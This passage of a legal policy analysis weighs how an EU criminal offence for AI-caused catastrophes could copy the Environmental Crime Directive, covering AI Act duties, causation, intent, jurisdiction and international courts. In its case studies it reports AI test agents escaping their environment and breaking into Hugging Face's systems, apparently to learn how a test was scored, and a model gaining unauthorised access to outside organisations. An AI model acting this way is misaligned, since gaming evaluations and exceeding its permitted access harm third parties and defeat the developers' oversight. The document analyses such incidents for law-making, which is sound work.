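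The article's minimum requirement covers only existing data, so a state that never recorded the size of corporate fines may have little to send. The list also does not single out qualified offences, so a state could report its convictions without showing whether any were for such offences, unless the common reporting format that the Commission must set under Article 23 includes them as a category.

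Article 25 requires the Commission to report by May 2028 on how far states have complied, and to evaluate the directive's impact by May 2031, including whether the list of offences needs updating. The first review will come too early to show much about enforcement, as some national laws will be barely a year old. Even by the second, there may be only a handful of qualified cases to examine.

### Has anyone faced a charge?

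No prosecution for a qualified offence under a law implementing the directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because most states were still writing their laws in the summer, and none can apply a new offence to conduct that ended before the law took effect. The damage then has to occur, and experts have to establish that it is widespread and will last.

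A case under older national offences gives some idea of how long a conviction can take. In June 2025 a court in Vicenza convicted eleven former managers over PFAS pollution from the Miteni chemical plant in northern Italy, which had contaminated the groundwater of an area with about 350,000 inhabitants. The charges included poisoning water and causing a disaster, and the sentences totalled 141 years. The authorities had learned of the contamination in 2013, twelve years before this first judgment, which the defendants could appeal.

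France has had its ecocide offence for five years. French media have reported a judicial investigation for ecocide into solvent pollution at a former industrial laundry near Lyon, but no conviction under Article L231-3 seems to have followed. Few cases were to be expected, because the offence requires both intention and damage lasting seven years. With so few cases, France offers little evidence yet on whether the offence deters anyone.

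The Miteni convictions show that prosecutors can win a case about a regional disaster without the new directive, if limitation periods are long and investigators have years to gather evidence. The directive's five-year minimum limitation period would barely cover an investigation of that length. States still drafting their laws could double their limitation periods, as Italy did, or start them at discovery, as France does.

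## An AI offence built on the same plan

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for an EU crime of causing or risking a catastrophe with AI, so an offence modelled on the Environmental Crime Directive is a thought experiment. Existing proposals and laws are narrower, and Italy has gone furthest.

At EU level, even civil liability for AI has stalled. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI get compensation. Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In the United States, the consultancy Gladstone AI suggested in a 2024 report for the State Department that publishing the weights (internal parameters) of powerful models could be a crime punishable by prison. Such an offence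 would punish one way of releasing a model, whether or not harm followed.

### Italy's crime of neglecting AI safety

Italy's Law 132/2025 made spreading deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison, and made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for other crimes, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence*. Those rules apply to people who misuse AI, while Article 437-bis of the criminal code, in force since 30 September 2026, applies to those who develop, sell or professionally use it.

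The article punishes anyone who omits required technical safety measures or human oversight for a "high-risk" AI system and thereby endangers someone's life or safety. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports a penalty of one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security. Tampering with such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten in the more serious case.

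The Italian crime does not require harm to occur, unlike the environmental directive's qualified offence. Rinaldini's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a commentary based mainly on the draft sent to parliament, explains that the omission must have caused a concrete danger. A breach of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is therefore not a crime in itself. The draft also covered gross negligence, with a reduced sentence, and the final package kept this, according to Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal*.

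The crime fits catastrophic risk poorly because Italy takes the term "high-risk" from the AI Act, where it mostly describes what a system is for, such as running critical infrastructure or policing borders. Rinaldini's example is software that filters job applications. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk in this sense merely by being powerful. If a chatbot helped somebody produce a dangerous pathogen, its developer would probably fall outside Article 437-bis.

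Italy's crime also took effect fourteen months before most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) confirms that Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026. The amendments postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, prosecutors will have to find the "required" measures elsewhere or wait.

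### Duties and fines in the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are a better basis for a catastrophe offence. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The risk may come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

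Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

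These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It does not appear to have issued any fines yet.

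Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. A company racing to launch may be willing to pay that, and the article sets no penalty for the executives who made the decision.

### Two routes through the treaty

The EU can adopt a directive under Article 83(2) TFEU only in an area where it has already harmonised the law. The AI Act meets this condition without much difficulty. Its full title includes the words "harmonised rules", it rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise laws for the single market, and the Council of the EU describes it as a set of horizontal rules protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an offence based on it could not cover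 a defence ministry's own systems.

The harder condition to meet is that criminal law must be "essential" to making the policy work. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read this strictly, requiring a serious and proven failure of enforcement that only criminal penalties can remedy. The environmental directive followed a decade of weak results, but the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models have been available for only four months, too short a time to show that they have failed.

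The market abuse directive, the first adopted under Article 83(2), offers a partial way round this. The EU adopted it in April 2014, on the same day as a regulation with much higher administrative fines. The legislators therefore did not wait to see whether the new fines would work, but they could point to ten years' experience with the old ones.

Supporters of an AI offence could argue that nobody should have to wait for a catastrophe to prove that fines do not prevent one. That argument is good for the gravest conduct, where the damage might exceed everything the company owns and therefore any fine it could pay, but much weaker for late paperwork. The Court of Justice generally leaves such judgments to the legislature unless they are plainly wrong, so a narrow offence might survive a legal challenge even now. The political case would be easier to make once the AI Office had caught a developer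 ignoring its duties.

The other route is to add a new area of crime to the list in Article 83(1), as the EU did for violations of its sanctions. The Commission proposed the addition in May 2022, every government agreed by November, and the directive defining the crimes followed in April 2024. The war in Ukraine explains much of that speed. It also helped that most countries already treated sanctions violations as crimes. Twelve used only criminal penalties, thirteen used either criminal or administrative penalties, and two used only administrative penalties.

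AI safety has no comparable base in national law, since Italy's crime is new and unusual. Adding an AI offence to the list could also prove difficult. In December 2021 the Commission asked to add hate speech and hate crime, and the governments do not appear to have reached the necessary unanimity since.

"Computer crime" is already on the list, and a 2013 EU directive relies on it to punish hacking. The category could support rules on people who use AI agents to break into computers, but stretching it to cover a developer that released a dangerous biology model would be difficult to justify. Article 83(2) is the more realistic route, because no single government could veto the directive, although one could still use the emergency brake.

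### Choosing the unlawful act

Following the environmental directive, the legislators would start with a list of breaches. Five duties in the AI Act are plausible candidates.

| Duty in the AI Act | When a breach would be clear | When it would be arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The developer ran no evaluation at all | Experts disagree about whether the tests were good enough |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer identified a grave risk and did nothing | The developer took some measures that proved too weak |
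| Report serious incidents | The developer hid an incident or lied about it | It was unclear whether the incident was serious |
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Anyone in the company could copy the model | A skilled attacker found an unknown flaw |
| Obey a formal request to restrict or withdraw the model | The developer kept selling it | The request was ambiguous |

The basic idea applies well to AI. Criminal courts would not have to decide from scratch how safe an AI model should be, just as they do not decide how much of a toxic metal a river can safely contain.

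The AI Act has few precise limits like the metal-plating factory's 0.1 milligrams per litre. A duty to "assess and mitigate" risk sets a goal without specifying how much risk may remain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* describes the same problem in the Italian draft, which left judges to decide whether a missing measure would have been adequate and how serious the negligence was.

A code of practice from July 2025 fills some of the gap. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and it sets firm deadlines of two to fifteen days for first reports of serious incidents. But it lets each developer write its own safety framework, including the level of risk it will accept. If breaking the framework were the crime, a developer that set strict limits would be easier to convict than one that set loose ones.

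A developer could not use a permit as a defence, because the AI Act does not require one to release a general-purpose model. This avoids the dispute over manifestly unlawful permits, but it also leaves honest managers without a document setting out what is allowed. The closest equivalent to a permit condition is a formal request under Article 93, through which the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Ignoring a specific written request would be a very clear breach.

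A cautious legislature would therefore list four kinds of conduct: releasing a model without evaluating it, doing nothing about a grave risk the developer has itself identified, hiding or falsifying incident reports, and defying a formal request. This would answer most of the objection about vagueness. The drawback is that a developer that made a poor but sincere effort would face only the Act's fines, but that seems acceptable while the science of AI safety is so unsettled.

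### A catastrophe, or the danger of one

Harm to people is easier to count than harm to ecosystems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law carries only civil penalties, but a criminal statute could use the same figures. "More than 50 people" is much less open to dispute than "widespread" or "long-lasting". The lower threshold for a base offence could come from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

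Requiring the catastrophe to have happened is a much worse fit for AI. After a polluter kills a lake, the police and courts can still prosecute the polluter. They might not be able to prosecute anyone after the worst outcomes covered by recital 110. The threat of prison is also a weaker deterrent at that scale, because an executive who accepts some risk of a disaster that would also kill them has little reason to fear being imprisoned for it.

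Italy's answer is an offence of concrete danger. It would work for some accidents, such as when an AI agent takes over a hospital's systems and the staff regain control just in time. It would work less well for misuse, because a model might be on sale for a year before anyone dangerous uses it, and until then a court could hardly find that only chance had prevented harm.

An aptness offence, like the one Hingst and Sina discuss for German environmental law, suits that situation better. The court would ask whether the model was *capable* of giving decisive help with killing many people and whether its safeguards were plainly inadequate. Developers already test for such capabilities, however imperfectly, but nobody can say with confidence how likely a particular model is to reach someone who would misuse it.

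The objections to aptness in environmental law also apply here. Experts would disagree, for example, about how much a model adds to what textbooks and search engines already offer. The aptness offence could again have a lower maximum sentence, perhaps five years, to keep sentences proportionate. The eight-year offence would then cover only cases in which the catastrophe occurred.

### Users and agents in the chain of causation

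With AI, somebody else may decide to do the harm, whereas pollutants flow from a factory pipe to a river without any further human decision. Criminal law often treats a free and informed decision by another adult as breaking the chain of causation. In *Kennedy* (2007), Britain's House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the victim had chosen to inject it.

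The chain of causation is harder to break when the duty exists to stop other people from doing harm. In 2013 a Stuttgart court convicted the father of a teenage gunman of negligent killing. The son had shot fifteen people dead in and around Winnenden in 2009 with a pistol that his father had not locked away. Rules on securing guns are meant to guard against misuse by others, as are the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

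The "Dieselgate clause" in Directive (EU) 2024/1203, which holds a seller responsible for the combined effect of many people using its product, is a useful template. An AI version could cover a developer that released a model in breach of its duties, if people's use of the model, or the model's own uninstructed actions, caused a catastrophe. It would need an express provision that a user's crime does not relieve the developer of liability, because the user might be a terrorist, unlike the mostly innocent drivers of diesel cars.

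Autonomous agents raise less of a problem in principle. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose free decision could break the chain of causation, so a court would probably treat it much like a machine that runs out of control. The difficulty is in proving causation, because a harmful act may result from one company's model, another's software and a third's instructions, and the records may not show which of them mattered.

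Italian civil law now eases this burden for victims. Studio Cataldi's *IA* describes rules that let them ask a court for technical documents and that create a presumption of causation when a breach preceded the damage. A criminal court could not adopt that presumption as easily, because the accused is innocent until proven guilty. A duty to keep detailed logs would help prosecutors more.

### Small probabilities and intention

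A chief executive who expects a model to cause mass deaths and launches it is guilty under any theory of fault. The realistic case is an executive who launches a model after being told that the chance of disaster is one in a hundred.

That executive has probably not acted intentionally under recital 26 of the directive, which refers to accepting the *likelihood* of the damage. A one per cent chance is not likely in the ordinary sense, and it would fall far short of Finland's "quite probable" standard. Yet a one per cent chance of killing a million people is, on average, as bad as killing ten thousand for certain. The directive's mental element was written for polluters who know roughly what their waste will do. It fits low-probability catastrophes badly, which is probably the most serious flaw in copying it.

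Romano, in *Criminal Negligence and Acceptable Risk in the EU’s AI Act*, notes that liability for producing dangerous things usually depends on negligence, which is difficult to apply to self-learning systems that behave unpredictably. Under the directive, serious negligence leads only to a base offence, so the executive in this example would face the lesser charge.

An aptness offence avoids much of the difficulty, because what the offender must know depends on what the prosecutor must prove. It is enough that the executive knew that the model could help somebody kill on a vast scale, that the safeguards did not work, and that the law required better ones, even if the executive did not think an attack was likely. An ordinary test report could contain all three facts.

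This makes a test report dangerous for a developer to have, just as a frank engineer's report is for a polluter. The AI Act reduces the temptation to avoid testing, because testing is itself a duty and releasing an unevaluated model would be on the list of breaches. A developer could still run undemanding tests and learn little from them.

### Prison terms and company fines

An AI offence could keep the directive's eight-year maximum and its ten-year maximum for intentional offences that cause a death. The ten-year maximum would cover most AI catastrophes, so the eight-year maximum would matter less than it does for damage to ecosystems.

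The directive's rules on company liability would also work for an AI offence, including the condition that the offence benefits the company. In AI cases that benefit is often speed. Mingo (2026) writes in *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* that under the Italian law a company can gain an advantage by saving on safety checks or staff, or by getting a system to market sooner. Hiring an outside supplier does not automatically remove the company's liability.

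Rinaldini notes that an Italian company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender. This rule goes further than the directive and is useful for AI development, where one team trains the model, another tests it, a third writes the safeguards, and the decision to release it emerges from several meetings.

Italy's draft set fines at 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A quota is worth at most €1,549 under the general rules, so the maximum fine is about €1.5 million. That is a tenth of the €15 million figure in Article 101 of the AI Act, and negligible for a large developer. Courts can also suspend licences or exclude the company from public contracts. The government left out a complete ban on doing business because it considered one disproportionate.

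A criminal fine on top of an AI Act fine could punish a company twice for the same conduct, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts. Since 2018 the Court of Justice has allowed some combinations of administrative and criminal proceedings, but only under clear rules that coordinate them and keep the total penalty proportionate. The simplest solution would be to leave ordinary company fines to the Commission and reserve criminal law for individuals and catastrophes.

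### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incident. One obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. An argument for coverage is that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its use.

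*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about this incident, so a charge of failure to report would be difficult to bring.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

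Even if a court found a breach of the Act, an offence copied from Article 3(3) would not apply. The break-in was serious for Hugging Face, but nobody died and no infrastructure collapsed. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it or accepted that it would probably happen. The agents' own aims do not count, because criminal intention has to belong to a person. The EU's 2013 directive on hacking would not apply either, because it also requires a person to have broken in intentionally.

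A base offence through serious negligence is more plausible. It would depend on whether the test environment was so poorly isolated that running the test was a patent breach of the duty of care. According to the Los Angeles Times, California made the related claim in a civil suit on 16 November 2026 that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court has yet to rule on that claim. The next developer to run a similar test behind similar barriers will find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

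An aptness offence would probably not apply either, unless a prosecutor could show that the agents were capable of causing mass deaths or comparable damage and that OpenAI's staff knew it. On these facts, a charge of serious negligence at most seems about right. It would be strange to punish an embarrassing and alarming accident that the company itself disclosed as severely as a catastrophe.

### A mass-casualty case

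A deliberate release is a harder test. In this invented case, a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a person with little training through most of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. The safety team sends the chief executive a memo asking for two months to build safeguards. A competitor is about to launch, so the chief executive releases the model on schedule. Five months later, a small group uses it to make a pathogen that kills 3,000 people.

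The developer identified a grave risk and did nothing about it, so the breach is clear. The table shows how the outcome changes with the facts under a direct copy of the directive and under a version that adds an aptness offence.

| Facts | Direct copy of the directive | With an aptness offence added |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive thought an attack likely and accepted it | Qualified offence, if the group's crime does not break the chain of causation | The same |
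| The chief executive thought the chance was one in a hundred | Probably only a base offence | Aptness offence |
| As in the row above, but the police stop the group in time | Base offence, if the release was likely to cause serious harm | Aptness offence |
| The company ran no tests and nobody knew what the model could do | Base offence for releasing it without an evaluation | The same, unless the law also covers serious negligence |

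A direct copy fails most plainly in the second row. Three thousand people are dead and the chief executive had a written warning, yet the more serious charge is unavailable because the probability stated in the warning was low. The base offence could carry a substantial sentence if legislators set a higher maximum for cases where people die, but a conviction for it would not condemn what the chief executive did.

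The last row shows a problem with both versions, since a company that chose not to test is better off than one that tested and ignored the result. Extending the aptness offence to serious negligence would fix this, but it would also expose people to criminal liability for honest mistakes about a technology that even its developers understand poorly.

Neither would apply in a fifth variation, where the developer had built reasonable safeguards and the group found a new way round them. There would be no listed breach and so no offence, however many people died. The lawful gravel mine in the wetland would likewise not be an offence under the environmental directive. A legislature that found this intolerable would need something like the "wanton" limb of the 2021 definition of ecocide, which would require judges to weigh an AI model's benefits against its dangers.

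### Chilled research and hidden incidents

Companies object that criminal liability will deter careful firms as well as careless ones. According to Decode39, industry observers complain that Italy exposes developers, executives and compliance officers to criminal liability before the technical standards under the AI Act are settled. An unnamed source told the outlet that Italy "has a culture where criminal liability is everywhere", and the article cites the conviction of Mauro Moretti, a former head of the state railways, over the 2009 Viareggio train disaster. Rinaldini warns that punishing every technical error would amount to strict liability and could drive the most prudent firms out of the market.

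Italy answered this concern by requiring at least gross negligence, a threshold the government took from a 2017 law on medical malpractice. That law was partly a response to "defensive medicine", in which doctors order needless tests to protect themselves from prosecution. Doctors did change their behaviour, which supports the companies' worry, but the law also shows that a legislature can respond without giving up on criminal law.

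An EU offence limited to the four clear breaches above would not affect most research. A university group studying how models deceive people does not release a model with systemic risk, and a start-up rarely trains one. Safety researchers at large developers are more exposed to prosecution because they build dangerous test cases on purpose. An express exception for controlled safety testing would be sensible, but it should not excuse a failure to control the test.

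The objection about hidden incidents is stronger. Regulators learn about most AI accidents from the companies that had them. If a report can become evidence against the engineer who wrote it, the company's lawyers will want to review it first, and some reports will leave out details or never be filed.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. A 2014 EU regulation generally bars states from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only because somebody reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation also does not affect national criminal law, so an AI directive would have to write the protection into the offence itself, for example by barring prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the person who made it.

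Hiding an incident should be one of the listed breaches. An engineer who reported an escaped agent the same day would then be safer than one who kept quiet, and a manager who ordered the silence would face a charge even if the agent had done no damage. Article 9 of the environmental directive creates a weaker incentive of this kind by letting states reward offenders who help the authorities. For AI, states should be required to offer that reward, because an incident may leave no visible damage to alert the regulator.

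## A regional law or a global treaty?

The most powerful AI models come from companies in the United States and China, so a criminal law that applies only in Europe might never reach those companies' executives. A global treaty could reach them, but only if the US and Chinese governments joined it and were willing to prosecute.

Legislators have four main options. The EU could adopt a directive, as it did for environmental crime. The members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) could add a crime to the Rome Statute, as Vanuatu has proposed for ecocide. A regional body could draft a convention and open it to non-member states, as the Council of Europe did for environmental crime in 2025. Or governments worldwide could agree on a treaty that requires each of them to punish the conduct in its own courts.

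| | EU directive | Rome Statute amendment | Council of Europe convention | Global treaty on national offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | EU states, normally without Denmark, and without Ireland unless it opts in | ICC members that accept the new crime | States that ratify | States that ratify |
| Speed so far | Four and a half years from proposal to national deadline (environmental crime) | No sign of a vote two years after the proposal (ecocide) | No ratifications eight months after opening (environmental crime) | Ten years from first draft to planned final conference (crimes against humanity) |
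| Whom courts can punish | People and companies | People only | People and companies | Both, if the treaty provides for it |
| Who enforces it | National courts, while the Commission can sue late states | The ICC, which relies on states for arrests | National courts, with a monitoring committee | National courts |
| Reach over US and Chinese developers | Good for companies that sell in the EU, poor for executives who stay at home | Only through harm in a member state, and under heavy US attack | Poor unless their governments join | Good if both governments join and prosecute |

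### What the EU route offers

The Council can adopt a directive under Article 83(2) TFEU without unanimity. When Denmark and Ireland stay out, adoption requires the votes of at least 55% of the participating states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. Most states missed the deadline for transposing the Environmental Crime Directive despite the threat of infringement proceedings, but the Rome Statute and the Council of Europe's conventions have no enforcement mechanism as strong.

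EU legislation is faster than a global treaty, but still slow. If the Commission proposed an AI offence in early 2027 and it followed the environmental directive's timetable, member states would have until mid-2031 to write it into national law. AI models change so quickly that its list of breaches might be out of date before any court applied it.

The EU's power over foreign companies comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the developer is based. A developer with European customers has revenue to lose and often assets that a court can seize.

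An AI crime directive could leave a gap in Ireland, where several American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their main European subsidiaries. The directive would not bind Ireland unless it chose to join. Other states could still prosecute, but Irish prosecutors, who are closest to the companies' European offices, would have no duty to do so.

### Article 12 and a foreign developer

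Article 12 of the Environmental Crime Directive determines which member states can try a case. States must claim jurisdiction on some grounds and may add others if they inform the Commission. An AI directive could copy these grounds.

Suppose the developer in the earlier mass-casualty case is based in California and sells access to its model throughout the EU. A group in Belgium uses the model to make a pathogen that kills people in Belgium and Germany. The table applies the grounds for jurisdiction in Article 12 to this case, leaving out offences on ships and aircraft.

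| Ground in Article 12 | Compulsory? | Who could prosecute the developer or its executives |
|---|---|---|
| The offence took place at least partly on the state's territory | Yes | Belgium, and probably any state where the developer sold the model, if releasing it there is the offence |
| Damage that is an element of the offence occurred there | Yes | Belgium and Germany |
| The offender is a national | Yes | France, if the chief executive is French |
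| The offender habitually lives there | No | The Netherlands, if a responsible manager lives in Amsterdam |
| The offence benefited a company established there | No | A state where the developer has a subsidiary that profited |
| The victim is a national or resident | No | Spain, if a Spanish tourist died in Brussels |
| The offence created a severe risk for the environment there | No | Any state the pathogen could reach, if the AI law replaced "the environment" with "public safety" |

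The damage ground works only if damage is one of the "constituent elements" of the offence. An aptness offence has no such element, because the prosecutor only has to prove that the model was capable of causing a catastrophe. If the police stopped the group before anyone fell ill, Germany could not rely on this ground. Legislators who choose an aptness offence should therefore make severe risk a compulsory ground.

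Jurisdiction also does not help where no offence exists. Suppose the developer blocks all European users, and a group in Canada uses the model to make a pathogen that later kills people in Germany. Germany could claim jurisdiction because the damage occurred there. But the offence requires a breach of the AI Act's duties, which did not apply because the developer never put the model on the EU market.

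Under Article 12(3), a member state that bases its jurisdiction on damage in its territory or on the offender's nationality may not make prosecution depend on a complaint from the country where the offence took place. Germany could therefore charge the Californian developer even if the US government thought the developer had done nothing wrong. If several member states have jurisdiction, they must cooperate to decide which will bring the case, with help from Eurojust where appropriate.

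### Getting an executive to court

The United States extradites its own citizens, but its 2003 agreement with the EU requires that the conduct be punishable by more than a year in prison in both the United States and the country requesting extradition. If people had died, a European prosecutor could argue that American manslaughter law covered the reckless release of an AI system. An aptness offence, which punishes conduct capable of causing harm even if none occurs, has no obvious American counterpart, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, carries only civil penalties. China's extradition law bars extraditing Chinese citizens.

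Volkswagen's diesel scandal created the same problem in reverse. American prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany's constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens to the United States, and Winterkorn never stood trial there. The FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a less senior manager, in January 2017 after he went on holiday to Florida, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

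An EU charge would put a foreign executive at similar risk, since police in any member state can act on a European Arrest Warrant. Being unable to visit Paris or Berlin is a real problem for someone who runs a global company. Such arrests can also harm the country that makes them. After Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States in 2018, China held two Canadians for almost three years.

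A 2016 EU directive allows a trial in the accused's absence if they received notice of it in good time and either knew the consequences of not attending or had a lawyer, appointed by them or the state, with authority to act for them in court. Otherwise, the convicted person has a right to a new trial. National law must also permit such trials. Italy's does in many serious cases, while Germany's generally does not, so the choice of country could decide whether there was a trial.

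Even a conviction may achieve little. In 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA officers, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric. The court tried them in their absence, and none of them went to prison in Italy.

Companies are easier to bring to court than individuals, because they can appear through lawyers and courts can enforce penalties against their European assets. Article 6 of the environmental directive does not require an executive to be convicted before a company can be held liable. An EU offence would therefore work against American and Chinese developers mainly by holding companies liable, even though the threat of prison for individuals is one of the main reasons for using criminal law.

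### Adding a crime to the Rome Statute

Under Article 121 of the Rome Statute, any member can propose an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General circulates to the others. At least three months later, the Assembly of States Parties, where each member has one vote, decides by simple majority whether to take up the proposal. If the members cannot reach consensus on the text, adopting it requires two-thirds of all members, currently 84 of 125.

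Most amendments bind every member once seven-eighths of the members, currently 110, have ratified them. But a change to the list of crimes binds only the members that accept it, starting one year after each one accepts. If a member has not accepted a new crime, the Court may not try that crime when the member's nationals commit it or when it happens on the member's territory.

Even after a successful vote, the law would therefore differ between members, and members have been slow to accept earlier changes. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) records that 46 members had ratified the 2010 amendments on the crime of aggression by November 2024. Only 18 had ratified a 2019 amendment that made starving civilians a war crime in civil wars.

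The same report contains the ecocide proposal that Vanuatu submitted in September 2024 with Fiji and Samoa. It uses the expert panel's 2021 definition and would make ecocide the Court's fifth crime. Vanuatu presented it to the working group that month, and in November added draft "elements", a more detailed list of what a prosecutor must prove. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026) report in *Ecocide Question* that the Democratic Republic of Congo later backed the proposal. They also report doubts about whether the definition is too broad and vague, and whether ecocide belongs in a court that has mostly dealt with harm to people. An AI offence would not face the last doubt, since its victims would usually be human.

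The proposal has made little formal progress since. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* quotes the head of Stop Ecocide International, who says the campaign is moving at "rocket speed" but that the working group spent 2025 mainly on the crime of aggression. Both can be true because support has grown faster in national parliaments than in the Assembly. As of early December 2026, the Assembly does not appear to have voted on whether to take up the proposal.

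Delay is normal in the International Criminal Court's Assembly of States Parties. Mexico's proposal on nuclear weapons and Trinidad and Tobago's proposal on drug trafficking have been before the members since 2009. At a special session in 2025, the Assembly postponed a decision on the Court's jurisdiction over aggression until another special session in 2029.

### What the ICC cannot do

Because the ICC tries only individuals, it could imprison a developer's chief executive but could not fine the developer or order it to withdraw a model. The court has no police, so it depends on states to arrest suspects, and the accused must normally be present at the trial. Judges can hold the pre-trial hearing on the charges without the suspect, as they did in September 2025 for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony.

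The crimes that the International Criminal Court can already prosecute would rarely cover a careless AI release. A crime against humanity, for example, must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. In December 2025 the prosecutor's office published a policy on pursuing environmental damage under the existing crimes, but the head of Stop Ecocide International told The Brussels Times that the policy cannot cover reckless harm in peacetime. Nor would it cover a developer that took reckless safety risks to beat a competitor.

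Neither the United States nor China is a member of the International Criminal Court, but the Court can still try their citizens in some cases. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) gives the example of Myanmar, which is also not a member. Its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, which is a member, and this gave the Court jurisdiction over part of the crime. If the members added an AI crime, the Court might similarly have jurisdiction over the release of an AI system in California that killed people in Germany.

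Article 121 could prevent this. It protects nationals of members that have rejected a new crime, but does not mention nationals of non-members. When the members adopted a war-crimes amendment in 2010, they recorded an understanding that non-members would have the same protection. If they did the same for an AI crime, the Court could try a German executive once Germany had accepted the crime, but not an American or Chinese one. The UN Security Council can refer cases to the Court regardless of nationality, but the United States and China can each veto a referral.

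The United States now wants to end the Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states. In September 2026 President Trump urged every member to leave the Court (Reuters, *Trump calls on all ICC members to resign immediately*, 2026). In October the administration announced sanctions on the Court that will take effect in April 2027 unless members meet US demands, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Trump wants the ICC to change Rome Statute rules* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article. The article names Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as supporters of the demands.

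The members are meeting in The Hague until 7 December. The International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that they moved the session from New York because of American sanctions and visa restrictions. The International Commission of Jurists' *Open Letter* (2026), which other civil society groups signed, cites reports that several members are considering limiting the Court's jurisdiction by amendment or resolution. An amendment on jurisdiction would need 110 ratifications, so a resolution would be quicker, though its legal force would be doubtful.

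The Court's members are under pressure to give up part of its existing jurisdiction. Even if they refuse, they are unlikely to use their influence to extend it, so this is a bad time to ask them for a new crime aimed largely at American and Chinese companies.

### Treaties that leave trials to national courts

A global treaty can leave prosecution to national courts. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from making or using chemical weapons, and to enact criminal penalties. The United States, China and Russia have all joined it, as well as treaties on torture and corruption that also require national offences. Their objection to the ICC therefore does not extend to every treaty on crime.

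Governments are preparing another treaty of this kind, on crimes against humanity. It grew out of a 2019 draft by the UN's International Law Commission, and the negotiating conference is due to meet in 2028 and 2029. In *Criminalising Catastrophe*, the lawyer Rohini Mehta (2026) describes the ICC as an under-resourced court of last resort and explains that the treaty would fill a gap by obliging states to prosecute at home. Conservation and legal groups want to add "environmental destruction" to its list of crimes. Mehta sees structural barriers to using the treaty for environmental harm, because it keeps the requirement of an attack on civilians.

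An AI treaty could avoid that requirement by defining its own offence. It could also cover companies and oblige each country to prosecute any suspect it will not extradite. This would suit China, which does not extradite its citizens but could try them itself. The weakness is that China and the United States would each decide whether to charge and convict their own developers. A government that regards its AI companies as a strategic asset might join the treaty without ever prosecuting them.

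### The Council of Europe's convention

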